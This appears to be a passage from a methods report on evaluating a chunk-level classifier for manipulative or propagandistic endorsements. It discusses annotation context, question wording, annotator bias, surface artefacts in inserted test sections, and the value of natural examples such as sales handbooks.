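| What the annotator reads | Middle of Mr Hale's sales notes, in the trial report | Chunk 2 of Text B |
|---|---|---|
| The passage alone | Endorsement | Endorsement |
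| Everything up to the end of the passage | Quotation | Endorsement |
| The whole text | Quotation | Endorsement, later withdrawn |

The correct label depends on what the developer is testing. For a chunk classifier, labels based on the passage alone are the fair standard, because the classifier receives no other text. A test of the whole scoring procedure needs labels from people who have read the whole text. If the developer wants to know what a model in training will learn, the middle row is the closest match, and annotators should see only as much earlier text as fits in a training window.

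Comparing the first and last rows also shows how much accuracy chunk scoring loses by ignoring context. If careful readers change 8% of their labels after reading the whole text, even an excellent chunk classifier will be wrong about roughly 8% of the passages. Having some annotators label the same passages twice, with no new context, would show how much of that 8% is indecision. Different people should do the readings with and without context, as in the Wikipedia test, because people can't forget context they have already read.

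The wording of the question also matters. *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas* (2026) compares two labelling schemes for propaganda in tweets. Agreement between annotators was 0.59 with one scheme and 0.31 with the other, which asked about the writer's intent. Annotators often found several intentions plausible. Asking what a text recommends is probably safer than asking what its author intended.

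Annotators' own views can also bias their labels. In early trials, Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues found that ordinary online workers rarely recognised propaganda they agreed with. Similarly, an annotator who has spent years in sales may see nothing wrong with a false deadline.

Some disagreement will remain even after good instructions and discussion. The developer can report results both for all texts and for those on which everyone agreed, as Wang and colleagues did. Their best model scored 75% with majority-vote labels and 77% on the dialogues with unanimous labels.

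### Why inserted sections may be too easy to find

An inserted section may differ from the handbook around it in vocabulary, sentence length or spacing, and a classifier can learn to detect the insertion from these differences. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) shows that such clues can make test results badly misleading. On ten sets of scientific texts used to test detectors of AI writing, a simple formula that used only surface features, not content, matched or beat the winning systems. On some sets, the main clue was blank space left over from how the human texts had been collected.

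If a formula that uses only punctuation and line lengths can pick out the inserted chunks, high recall on that test is weak evidence that a scoring rule works. The paper therefore recommends making the formatting uniform and publishing the formula's score with every test set. Ghorbanpour and Fraser's shuffled sentences avoid this problem because they have no single join to detect.

The best way to avoid a join is to change as few words as possible. For example, an honest handbook might include an instruction for staff to mention that today's price ends at six "in weeks when it does". Changing the quoted words to "even in weeks when it does not" makes the instruction deceptive without altering the rest of the text. The two versions also make a useful test pair, since only the second should get a high score.

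Inserted sections can also be too easy because people who write test cases know what the cases are supposed to show and tend to make it clear. A real manager who recommends false deadlines might spread the advice over three chapters and never state it outright. On the other hand, a real handbook with such advice may be pushy throughout, which could help a classifier that reads the whole text. An honest handbook with one inserted section lacks that clue.

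The developer therefore also needs some natural examples as a check. *EditPropBench* examined 199 real papers to see whether the kind of problem in its synthetic manuscripts also occurs in practice. Even 50 real texts with endorsing passages would be useful. If a rule finds 90% of 200 inserted sections but only 70% of 50 natural ones, the gap is too large to attribute to chance.

The way the developer finds those 50 texts also affects which kinds of manipulation the test covers. Wang and colleagues used a list of 175 key phrases and a small classifier to choose film dialogues for labelling, so annotators never saw manipulation that both methods missed. A natural test set collected that way would leave out the polite cases that a small classifier is most likely to miss. Training manuals that surfaced in court cases would be a better source, because people found them through the harm they did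 rather than through their wording.
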